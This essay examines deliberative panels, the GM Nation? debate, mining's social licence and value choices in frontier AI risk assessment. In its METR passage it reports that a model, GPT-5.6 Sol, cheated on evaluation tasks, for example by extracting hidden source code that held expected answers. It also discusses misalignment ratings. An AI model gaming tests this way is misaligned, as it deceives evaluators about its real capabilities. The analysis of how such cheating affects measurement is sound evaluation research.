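The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* objects that participants may have fallen for the sunk cost fallacy. The $1.4 billion was spent whatever they chose, so they should have compared only future costs and benefits. The worry is fair for any panel that meets when a project is a third built, although politicians can make the same mistake.

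The participants' main complaint was that they had too little time to talk. Each of the four small-group sessions lasted an hour and had nine or ten people, so each person could expect at most about seven minutes to speak. The groups also used part of that hour to draft a question for each side's experts.

Moon's promise probably helped people take the work seriously. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argues that participation works better when people expect the government to adopt the outcome. A later Korean exercise on spent fuel went badly enough that its chairman resigned and called it half-hearted, though the industry ministry rejected that description (Kim Bo-kyung, *Ministry of Industry*).

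### Britain asks anyone who wants to come

Britain's government took almost the opposite approach in 2003, when it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board first held workshops in which ordinary people said what they wanted to discuss, so the public had more influence over the question than in South Korea. That summer the board ran a six-week national debate called "GM Nation?", in which anyone could attend or organise a meeting. People held several hundred meetings, and about 37,000 people returned a feedback form.

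The board knew that such people might not be typical, so it also recruited 77 members of the public who weren't already involved in the issue and put them into ten small groups. Each group met twice, with two weeks in between to read and talk to others.

More than half of those who returned the form said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups began with less fixed views and saw more possible benefits, such as new medicines, but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more. The board concluded that people were generally uneasy about GM, that few wanted the crops soon, and that many distrusted both the government and the companies.

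The forms can be criticised for counting only the people who chose to turn up. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* makes the general point that self-selected meetings attract lobbyists and people with very strong feelings. A team led by Tom Horlick-Jones and including Gene Rowe evaluated the British debate and surveyed a representative sample. About 36% of the sample opposed GM food and 13% supported it, while a large group was neither for nor against. So the forms greatly exaggerated how firm the opposition was, but they correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters. Many people in the survey also shared the worries of those at the meetings.

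The debate also had a small budget and was badly timed. The government's scientific review appeared a few days after the meetings ended, and the results of large field trials of GM crops came out only in October, so people argued about the crops' effects on wildlife without the best evidence. The 1996 American committee would have wanted a second round of discussion once the trial results were published.

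Ministers replied in March 2004 that they would not ban GM crops as a class but would judge each one separately. They approved one type of maize in principle, subject to conditions, and opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape used in the trials, mainly because the trials had found harm to wildlife. The maker of the maize withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops therefore got most of what they wanted, but the debate probably had little to do with it.

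On Arnstein's ladder, GM Nation? was consultation. Shin-Kori was closer to delegated power, though only on a question that President Moon had chosen. The British method was better at finding out what worried people, and the Korean one at finding out what a typical group would choose after hearing both sides. A government could use open meetings to collect concerns and then ask a panel chosen by lot to weigh them, but it would still have to tell people beforehand how it intended to use the panel's answer. Moon did that before the panel was selected, whereas the British government had promised little more than a public reply.

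## The case for requiring a social licence

A panel drawn from a whole country, like South Korea's, can easily outvote the people who live beside a reactor. Those neighbours would have more say if the company needed a social licence, meaning their continuing acceptance, as well as a legal permit. They could refuse something the government had allowed, and withdraw their acceptance later if the company broke its promises.

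The argument for requiring a social licence is that a permit shows only that a government agreed. That government may sit far from the site and collect royalties from the project. It also usually gives permission before anyone has seen how the company behaves. So a company that puts people in danger should have to win their acceptance separately, and keep it. The idea took hold in mining, largely because companies had learned that angry neighbours could stop a mine.

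### A permit from the capital

People in mining usually credit the phrase "social licence" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome. According to *The social license to operate* (2019), a history of the term in mining, he used it at a World Bank meeting in March 1997 to explain why a legal licence was not enough for mines in developing countries. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reports his view that a company needs two kinds of approval, a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. A company that neglects the second can get stuck in lawsuits and never start digging.

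Cooney popularised the phrase but didn't invent it. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that a Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996 and the head of an Australian bank used it that August, both as if their listeners already knew it. He didn't find out who coined it.

One of his early examples shows what mining companies were worried about. The Australian company BHP ran a mine at Ok Tedi in Papua New Guinea that sent sediment down a long river system. Landholders sued, and BHP settled in June 1996. That December its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, said that a company needed a "social licence", or broad community consent. He admitted that BHP had talked to people along the river but hadn't listened carefully enough, and had partly overlooked the group living where the sediment was worst.

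Mining companies are unusually vulnerable to local opposition because they can't move the ore, whereas a company that wants to build a factory can look for another town. A mining company may spend years and billions of dollars before it sells anything, and its trucks may depend on a single road, so a few hundred people who control that road can do it a lot of damage. They often have reason to, since much of the tax goes to the national capital while the dust and dirty water stay nearby.

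### How researchers explain acceptance

Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied why some pulp and paper mills cut pollution further than the law required. In *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004), they wrote that a company needs three licences. Regulators grant the legal licence, investors and lenders grant the economic licence as long as they expect a profit, and neighbours, campaigners and the wider public grant the social licence.

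The three affect one another. A mill's permit may allow a foul smell, for example, but if enough neighbours complain, the regulator may tighten the permit or a big customer may buy its paper elsewhere. The neighbours' power comes partly from the regulator and the customer. Investors, however, may refuse to pay for the filter that would remove the smell.

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, who advised mining companies, were more interested in how much acceptance a company has. They proposed four levels:

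| Level | How people behave | What the company needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They block roads, sue or protest | |
| Acceptance | They put up with the project | Legitimacy: people think it respects local rules and customs |
| Approval | They support the project | Credibility: people think it is honest and keeps its promises |
| Psychological identification | They see the project as partly their own and defend it | Trust: people rely on it to look after their interests |

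"Legitimacy" in the table means perceived legitimacy only. A company could reach the top level by being very well liked.

Thomson and Boutilier also measured the licence by asking people how strongly they agreed with statements about the company and averaging the answers. An average can hide a serious conflict. If 60% of a town give a mine 5 out of 5 and the other 40% give it 1, the average is 3.4, which looks like mild approval even though the 40% might be ready to block the road.

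Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, tried to explain how people come to accept a mine. They followed residents of an Australian mining region over time and asked about the quality of their contact with company staff, whether the company treated them fairly, and the harm the mine did to social infrastructure such as housing and health services. All three affected acceptance through trust. Residents who had good contact with the company and felt fairly treated were more likely to trust it, and those who trusted it were more likely to accept the mine.

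The researchers used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each step in such a chain is linked to the next. With invented figures, suppose that residents who rate a company one point fairer trust it half a point more, and that each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. One extra point of fairness then goes with 0.3 points more acceptance:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Following people over time helps show which change came first. But residents who wanted the mine all along may also remember their meetings with the company more favourably, so the figures can't prove that fair treatment causes acceptance.

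In a master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) tested the model on data from a consultancy project near a mine in southern Portugal and got similar results. Kleene thought that Moffat and Zhang had measured a mine's impacts poorly, so she separated the good impacts from the bad and found that the good ones had more influence on acceptance. Kleene also separated trust in a company's integrity from trust in its competence, which is sensible because a company can be honest and still build an unsafe dam.

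If these studies are right, a company can't win acceptance just by paying for a football pitch. But they also suggest that pleasant staff and well-run meetings could raise acceptance without making the mine any safer.

### What a blockade costs

*Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of how much conflict costs a mining company. A major mine that cost $3 billion to $5 billion to build reportedly lost about $20 million for each week that conflict delayed production. The company can still mine the ore later, but its revenue is delayed while it keeps paying interest and wages. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $1 billion, or between a fifth and a third of the cost of building the mine.

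Two of the researchers, Davis and Franks, did more than 40 interviews with mining and energy executives, insurers, industry associations and others, according to State of the Planet (2016). Pollution was the most common subject of dispute, and delay was the largest cost. Some companies lost whole projects. At Esquel in Argentina, where residents opposed the use of cyanide, the owners wrote off $379 million and gave up $1.33 billion of reserves, according to *Conflict with communities a big cost to business* (2014). *Community conflict can cost miners up to $20m a week* reports that another company counted $6 billion in costs over two years.

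These figures are rough. They come largely from the industry, and managers may blame protesters for delays that had several causes. The $20 million figure applies only to very large mines. Still, the sums are big enough that even a company interested only in profit would often benefit from listening to its neighbours.

It would listen much less to neighbours who couldn't hurt it. Suppose that a company could spend $50 million on safer waste disposal and proper consultation, which would cut the chance of a blockade from 30% to 10%. How much that saves depends on how long residents could keep the road closed:

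For 26 weeks: 0.20 × 26 × $20 million = $104 million

For 4 weeks: 0.20 × 4 × $20 million = $16 million

The company would spend the money in the first case but not in the second, even though the pollution is the same. Franks and colleagues discuss the perverse results of focusing too much on costs. Companies care about a social licence because conflict is costly, but this makes the licence depend on people's power to disrupt, and the poorest and most scattered communities often have the least power to do so.

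### Dupax del Norte, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Woggle Corporation announced that it had a permit from the national Mines and Geosciences Bureau to explore for minerals on about 3,100 hectares of Dupax del Norte, a town in the northern Philippines. Woggle belongs to Metals Exploration, a London company that already ran the Runruno gold mine in Quezon, another town in the same province. Metals Exploration planned to process any new ore at Runruno.

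Woggle was supposed to consult residents of the five villages in the exploration area, but local officials disagreed about whether it had. Woggle held a meeting in the village of Oyao on 15 August, but the village chairman described it as only an "information and education campaign", and his council refused to certify that Woggle had consulted residents. The provincial board asked the bureau to cancel the permit, but two days later, after a briefing from Woggle, it voted to issue its own certificate. The town council then unanimously refused to issue one.

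On 17 September residents of Bitnong, another of the five villages, put up barricades. In October a judge ordered the protesters to stop blocking the road, police removed the barricades, and Woggle resumed exploring. The protesters then rebuilt the barricades. On 23 January 2026 more than 300 police officers confronted over 200 protesters and arrested seven of them, including six Indigenous women. Prosecutors dismissed the cases, and the blockade continued the next day.

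The bureau suspended the permit on 5 February. It cited force majeure, a legal term for events beyond a party's control, and said the continuing opposition raised concerns about public safety. Woggle protested that it had kept to its permit and that the government should have dealt with the barricades. In March the company told a Senate hearing that it would remove its equipment, and the equipment was gone by July.

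The residents therefore stopped a company that had a permit and a court order. But the bureau never accepted that they had a right to refuse. It treated their refusal as a temporary hazard, and the suspension lasts only until the site is safe to work on again. Residents kept asking the bureau to cancel the permit.

The blockade also did less damage to the company than it might seem. Metals Exploration's local subsidiary said that Runruno would close by the end of 2026 and partly blamed the suspension, but it had also run out of ore there. Companies can lose a mine for reasons unrelated to the neighbours. They can also keep working without a social licence, as Woggle did for a while when protected by its court order, so continued operation is poor evidence that people accept a company.

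### Nobody issues the licence

No office issues social licences, so a company can simply announce that it has one. The phrase has no agreed definition either. When managers at a Canadian forestry company looked for a definition in the 1990s, they "made one up", as one of them recalled.

Vanclay defends the idea of a social licence but rejects this use of it. He says communities grant the licence and companies can't award it to themselves. Open protest shows that a company doesn't have one, but the absence of protest doesn't show that it does, since people may be afraid or may not have heard of the project. This is sensible, but Vanclay also thinks a social licence is only a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it. If so, it's hard to see how residents could disprove a company's claim to have one.

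A survey by an independent body would be better than the company's word, particularly if the body set the questions and the passing mark in advance. A local vote would be clearer still. At Esquel, about four in five voters rejected the mine in 2003. But somebody would still have to decide whom to ask. Taylor, in *Fragmented Voices, Unified Principles*, found that the "community" around a large project is remarkably diverse, though the literature often portrays it as uniform. At Dupax del Norte, a village, a town and a province gave different answers within a month. People in Quezon might have given yet another, since taxes from the Runruno mine had helped make their town one of the richer in the country's official ranking.

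Researchers have also run national surveys. In *National level paths to the mining industry’s Social Licence to Operate*, Moffat and others tested a model of acceptance on 1,091 people across Finland. *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, by Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, compared Australia, China and Chile. These surveys show what the public thinks of mining, but they can't determine whose view should count for more if 70% of a country wants more copper and 70% of the people in a valley don't want the mine there.

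Some people think the licence gives opponents too much power. In The Canadian Press' *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016), critics complain that such an ill-defined term undermines legal and regulatory processes. They have a point, because an elected government may spend years hearing evidence and weighing everyone's interests, and then a determined group may block the result by declaring that it never gave permission. But Dupax del Norte is a weak example for them. If the village and town councils were right that Woggle hadn't properly consulted anyone, the protesters were defending the official process against a government that had ignored it.

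### Keeping the peace

John Owen and Deanna Kemp argued in *Social licence and mining* (2013) that companies use the term "social licence" mainly to keep opposition down. A company with that aim will do what it takes to avoid trouble, which may involve much less than finding out what sort of development people want, or whether they want the mine at all.

Cooney, in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, partly supports them. He says the idea came from inside the industry, as companies learned more about managing the political and social risks around their projects. These were risks to the company, such as a farmer who might block the road, and a company can deal with that risk by hiring guards or a public relations firm. The mine's waste, by contrast, may be a risk to the farmer.

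But people can use a term for purposes its inventors didn't have in mind. Cooney notes that opponents of mining now treat the need for a social licence as an inviolable principle. His own hopes for it were wider, and in *People, participation and partnership* (2000) he wrote that everyone a mine affects, directly or indirectly, should be able to take part in decisions. Vanclay likewise thinks the idea can strengthen communities and encourage companies to consider their views, although people sometimes misuse it.

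Owen and Kemp are right that the word "licence" guarantees none of this. In Dupax del Norte, Woggle held a public forum five days before the barricades went up. A protest leader complained that only three people were allowed to speak against the mine, and that several provincial officials had left before they got their turn. A company could describe such a forum as part of earning its social licence.

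### Accepting what you can't refuse or don't know about

When a mine pays most of the wages in a town, a resident may tell a surveyor that she accepts it because she needs the income, even though she wishes she could make a living some other way. *Social licence* examines a 2004 agreement between a diamond company and an Inuit organisation, and its effects in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic. General acceptance of the development was uneven and reflected unequal decision-making power.

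People's acceptance of a company can still mean something when they depend on it. Most people work for money, and a town may reasonably decide that good jobs are worth some dust. But a company is wrong to take acceptance as a sign of goodwill when it has itself removed the alternatives, for instance by polluting the river that people used to fish in.

Ignorance is a worse problem. In 2015 a waste dam collapsed at the Samarco iron mine in Brazil and killed 19 people. Before that, few people had considered the dam a significant danger to nearby residents. A survey the week before might have found plenty of support for the mine, but residents could hardly have accepted a danger they didn't know about.

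Moffat and Zhang's results make this more worrying. People who trust a company have less reason to check its work, and most residents couldn't inspect a dam anyway. This saves everyone a lot of effort if the company deserves their trust, but if it doesn't, the friendly meetings that raised acceptance may also have stopped people from asking about the dam.

### How consent differs

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than a social licence gives them. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, calls on governments to consult them in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. Consent is free when people give it without threats or pressure, and informed when they know what they are agreeing to.

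| | Social licence | Free, prior and informed consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Affected people, with no fixed boundary | An Indigenous people, through its own representatives |
| When | Throughout the life of the project | Before the government approves the project |
| What they have to know | No set requirement | Enough to understand the project and its effects |
| Who has to seek it | The company, usually because it chooses to | The government, under the UN declaration |

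Carnegie Council's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* argues that companies that accepted consent as the standard would have to give people critical information and enough time to decide, neither of which a social licence necessarily requires. They would also have to treat the community more as a partner than as an obstacle. When pressed, companies rarely agree that a social licence means consent, according to an extract from the same commentary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, which suggests they are well aware of the difference.

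Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the declaration gives Indigenous peoples a veto, and it is not binding in the way a treaty is. It also doesn't help people whose land claims the authorities haven't recognised. At Dupax del Norte, Woggle said it had a certificate from the national commission on Indigenous peoples confirming that the area contained no recognised Indigenous communities or ancestral lands. Yet Indigenous people were among those jailed for opposing the exploration. A human rights coalition also alleged that somebody had used sign-up sheets for aid parcels as proof of consent.

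A social licence is broader here because people can withhold it without an official certificate. A farmer without recognised land rights can join a blockade. But she has no right to the company's data, and no court will stop the drilling just because she objects.

### Acceptance and the right to impose a risk

A careful survey of people living near a mine can measure the company's perceived legitimacy. This is worth knowing for its own sake, and a sudden drop may be the first sign that something has gone wrong. But the survey is weaker evidence of normative legitimacy. People may approve of the company because they like its staff or haven't heard about its dam, and neither reason gives the company the right to endanger them.

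People's acceptance of a risk is a much better reason to allow it when they know the main dangers and could refuse without serious hardship. Anyone who, like Locke, bases authority on consent should take such acceptance very seriously. If residents have read the engineers' report on the dam, have other ways to earn a living and still vote for the mine, an outsider would need a good argument to overrule them.

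A refusal isn't always decisive either. Residents may believe a false story about a mine, or object to a power line that a hospital in the next valley badly needs. They should get a hearing and an honest answer, but the people who need the hospital also have a claim.

Even fully informed neighbours can accept a risk only for themselves. A dam may bring jobs to the village next to it and flood a town 50 kilometres downstream, and waste may still be dangerous after today's voters have died. At Ok Tedi, BHP partly overlooked the people whose river received the most sediment. Support from every household near the mine wouldn't have given the company the right to put sediment in those people's river.

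## How far value choices change the result of an AI risk assessment

Anyone who accepts or refuses a risk, whether an official, a panel of residents or a mine's neighbours, relies on an estimate of it. If values affect that estimate, they have already influenced the decision. The size of this effect varies among published assessments of frontier AI. In one, a scoring rule changes the result about 24-fold, while in others values make no difference.

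### Which harms get onto the list

Between 2023 and 2026 OpenAI put persuasion on its list of tracked risks, took it off, and put most of it back. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) traces these changes through the company's documents. The Preparedness Framework of December 2023 gave persuasion its own scale from low to critical, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because OpenAI now limited the framework to severe harms, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still meant to deal with persuasion through its usage policies, but without published thresholds. In May 2026 it published another framework to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It covered harmful manipulation, a somewhat narrower version of the old category.

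Maynard found little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in the meantime. Regulators had simply begun to influence the list.

Setting a safety framework's threshold at thousands of deaths is a value choice that no experiment could prove right. The attack in the invented biological case, with 1,000 deaths, would arguably fall just below that threshold. A campaign that swung a close election might kill nobody, so it would fall below the threshold even if everyone agreed that it was certain to happen.

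Maynard compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and thinks four things decide which harms a company keeps in its own framework: whether it can measure them, how severe they are, whether anyone can audit them, and how much of a competitive disadvantage tackling them would create. The first involves a value choice as well as a technical limit. A company can't keep to a threshold that it can't measure, but leaving a harm out for that reason treats it as small, when all anyone knows is that it is hard to measure.

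Documents are better evidence of what a company listed than of its reasons. Maynard also developed the paper from a draft he made with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the companies he examines. But the dates and definitions are public, so readers can check what the paper says about persuasion without trusting Maynard or the model.

Companies also differ in how they treat cyberattacks. OpenAI rates every major model on cybersecurity. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills too, but it left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough. That argument again depends on how bad a harm has to be before it counts.

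### Where the chain of harm begins

It is harder to see how values affect the second step, mapping how a harm could happen, because companies publish less about it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically. Smaller groups named underlying causes, such as the profit motive or the concentration of power in a few companies.

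An assessor can describe the same event in two ways, without factual error in either, and make different remedies look sensible. Starting the story of an AI-assisted fraud with the criminal makes better filters and policing look like the remedy, while starting it with the company that released the tool to beat a rival makes limits on release look more sensible.

Other mapping choices are factual. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from the company's internal use than from customers' use, which incidents could prove wrong.

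### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the method. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, measured in human working time, is the model's 50% time horizon.

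Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
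|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 16 hours. It cheats on four attempts, and of the other six, it succeeds on three and fails on three.

Cheats count as failures: 3 ÷ 10 = 30% success

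Cheats left out: 3 ÷ 6 = 50% success

Cheats count as successes: 7 ÷ 10 = 70% success

If 16 hours were the only length tested, the model's horizon would seem to be below 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 under the second and above 16 under the third.

Much of this choice is methodological. If METR wants to know whether a model can write the software, a stolen answer isn't evidence that it can. Leaving the cheats out can also bias the result, because a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. With Sol, this left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Evaluators can reduce cheating by closing loopholes, and perhaps by changing the wording of prompts and instructions, which METR thinks affects how often models cheat.

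The value judgement lies in deciding what the score is for. A firm that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone concerned about AI agents escaping from a test environment has reason to treat some of the cheating as a worrying success, because finding a hidden answer takes skills that an escaping agent could use. METR's standard rule gives the lowest of the three figures, so a government that feared missing a dangerous model much more than raising a false alarm might not want to rely on that figure alone.

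The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of about 24 (270 ÷ 11.3) or more. The missing data create more uncertainty than that choice does, because even with the rule fixed, the confidence interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to about five and a half years of full-time work.

METR decided that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The scoring rule therefore made little difference to METR's verdict. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

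METR's interpretation of the cheating is more debatable. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol misbehaving, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to hide it. This view is reasonable, but a more suspicious reader could see the same cheating as simply bad news, and measuring the time horizon more precisely wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

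### Has Anthropic's research doubled its pace?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 that its measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November finding that the pace had roughly doubled was based on an estimate of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not count the latest unreleased models, was about 1.7.

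These differences have little to do with values. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR had more data. The choice to include other companies' models depends on whether the question is about Anthropic or the whole industry.

Values matter more when the estimate is close to the threshold. Days after METR's report, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 with its own estimate of 1.88. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28 and notes that 32 of the company's 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz replied that the company couldn't rule that out.

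They were using the same numbers but disagreed about who had to prove what. The meat inspectors' formula works here too if one treats 32% as a rough probability that the pace has doubled, and lets *k* be how many times worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. Anthropic should then act as if it had crossed the threshold when:

0.32 > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), so *k* > 2.1

Anyone who thinks a missed crossing is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm should side with Mowshowitz. That figure is only a guide, because the refits show how unstable the trend estimate is, which isn't quite the same as the probability of a doubling. But 2.1 is low, and people who worry about AI systems improving themselves would surely put the ratio much higher.

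The definition matters as well. METR's tentative view, Lorica reports, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one:

1 + (0.9 × 0.80) = 1.72

A threshold for total acceleration is therefore easier to cross than one for acceleration due to AI.

The day after the release, Anthropic reversed its verdict and said it had met the threshold. It announced this in an update to its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had not measured anything new about Mythos 5.2. Its policy applies when the company "observes or expects" the acceleration, and it now relied on what it expected from future models.

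Anthropic and METR had already disagreed in a similar way about whether the models of the summer had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data, so the two were working from much of the same evidence.

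### What "low" and "High" mean

Anthropic mostly expresses its estimates in words. In its August risk report it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and says that any resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers have to supply their own numbers. Suppose that one takes these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, and another takes them to mean 5% and 60%:

First reader: 0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.3% chance of catastrophe

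Second reader: 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 2% chance of catastrophe

Both could accept every sentence in the report and still disagree nearly sevenfold about the risk.

Ratings in different companies' documents are harder still to compare. In a post about a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low", as a security blog notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI rates capability instead. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the company's models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

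| Assessment | Rating | What the company rated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, models of summer 2025 | Misalignment: "very low, but not fully negligible" | Risk |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Misalignment: "low" | Risk |
| | Can help make known biological or chemical weapons, but not novel ones | Capability |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry; below High in AI self-improvement | Capability |
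| OpenAI, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement | Capability |

OpenAI can rate a model "High" without judging its release to be a high risk. It released GPT-5.6 because it judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the danger. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and who can reach it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, so this test can delay a release. But, like most of its competitors, OpenAI hasn't said how much remaining risk it will tolerate.

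Anthropic's biological tests raise the same difficulty. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

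Anthropic's August report also updated the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. The new wording is more specific, which should help. But when a company rewrites a threshold in the same document that applies it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the results influenced the wording.

### What experts and the public worry about

If values affect assessments this much, it matters whose values they are. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers from around the world between 20 June and 22 July 2024. They compared some of the answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

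| | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Its benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The public and researchers agreed much more about harms than about benefits. When they picked harms from a list, both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was reduced social contact. Experts who correct the public's beliefs about danger may therefore not be addressing the main disagreement, which is about benefits.

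Only 3.4% of the researchers' answers about their main worry named existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. The figure for existential risk depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, but many people would group these with existential risk. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the four together cover at most 10.4% of answers, about the same share as malicious use.

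A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to destroy jobs might well name jobs as their main worry. So an assessor can't tell from the survey how likely extinction is, or even how likely researchers think it is.

The sample has other weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, or 4.3%. The response rate they report, 7.6%, matches the share who started the survey. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. All of them answered more than two years ago, long before the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The study compares researchers worldwide with the public of one country, although a check on the British researchers found no substantial differences.

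MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a much darker picture. In it, 272 experts, many of whom work on AI risk or policy, judged the likelihood and severity of 24 risks. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments take no new measures. They expected the most severe harms from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. OpenAI's system cards don't rate competitive dynamics or the centralisation of power.

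The MIT researchers say that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. If catastrophe means mass death, they are right. Ten per cent over five years is about 1 in 48 a year, roughly 100 times the limit that Britain's safety regulator sets for industrial accidents killing 50 people. People with very different attitudes to risk could agree that this is too high.

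However, the study also counts $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Someone who thinks that a million deaths is in a different class from a collapse of privacy could accept all the experts' estimates and still reject the headline. The estimates are also hard to believe when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

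1 − 0.90^18 ≈ 85%

The risks overlap, so the experts needn't believe anything that extreme. But they rated each risk separately, and people who do this can easily end up with a total they wouldn't have given if asked for it directly.

Pew Research Center last compared the views of AI experts and the American public in April 2025, using an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults for the public's views. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of experts. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked the public again in late June 2026, the figure was 52%, almost the same as two years before, although AI had improved greatly in between. There is no comparable new figure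 for experts, so the gap may have narrowed or widened.

### Values or missing evidence

The strongest argument that these disagreements are about values is the choice of which harms to assess. Even if someone could show exactly how many votes a persuasion campaign would change, OpenAI would still have to decide whether to include persuasion in a framework about deaths and economic damage. It would also have to decide how little remaining risk makes its protections "sufficient".

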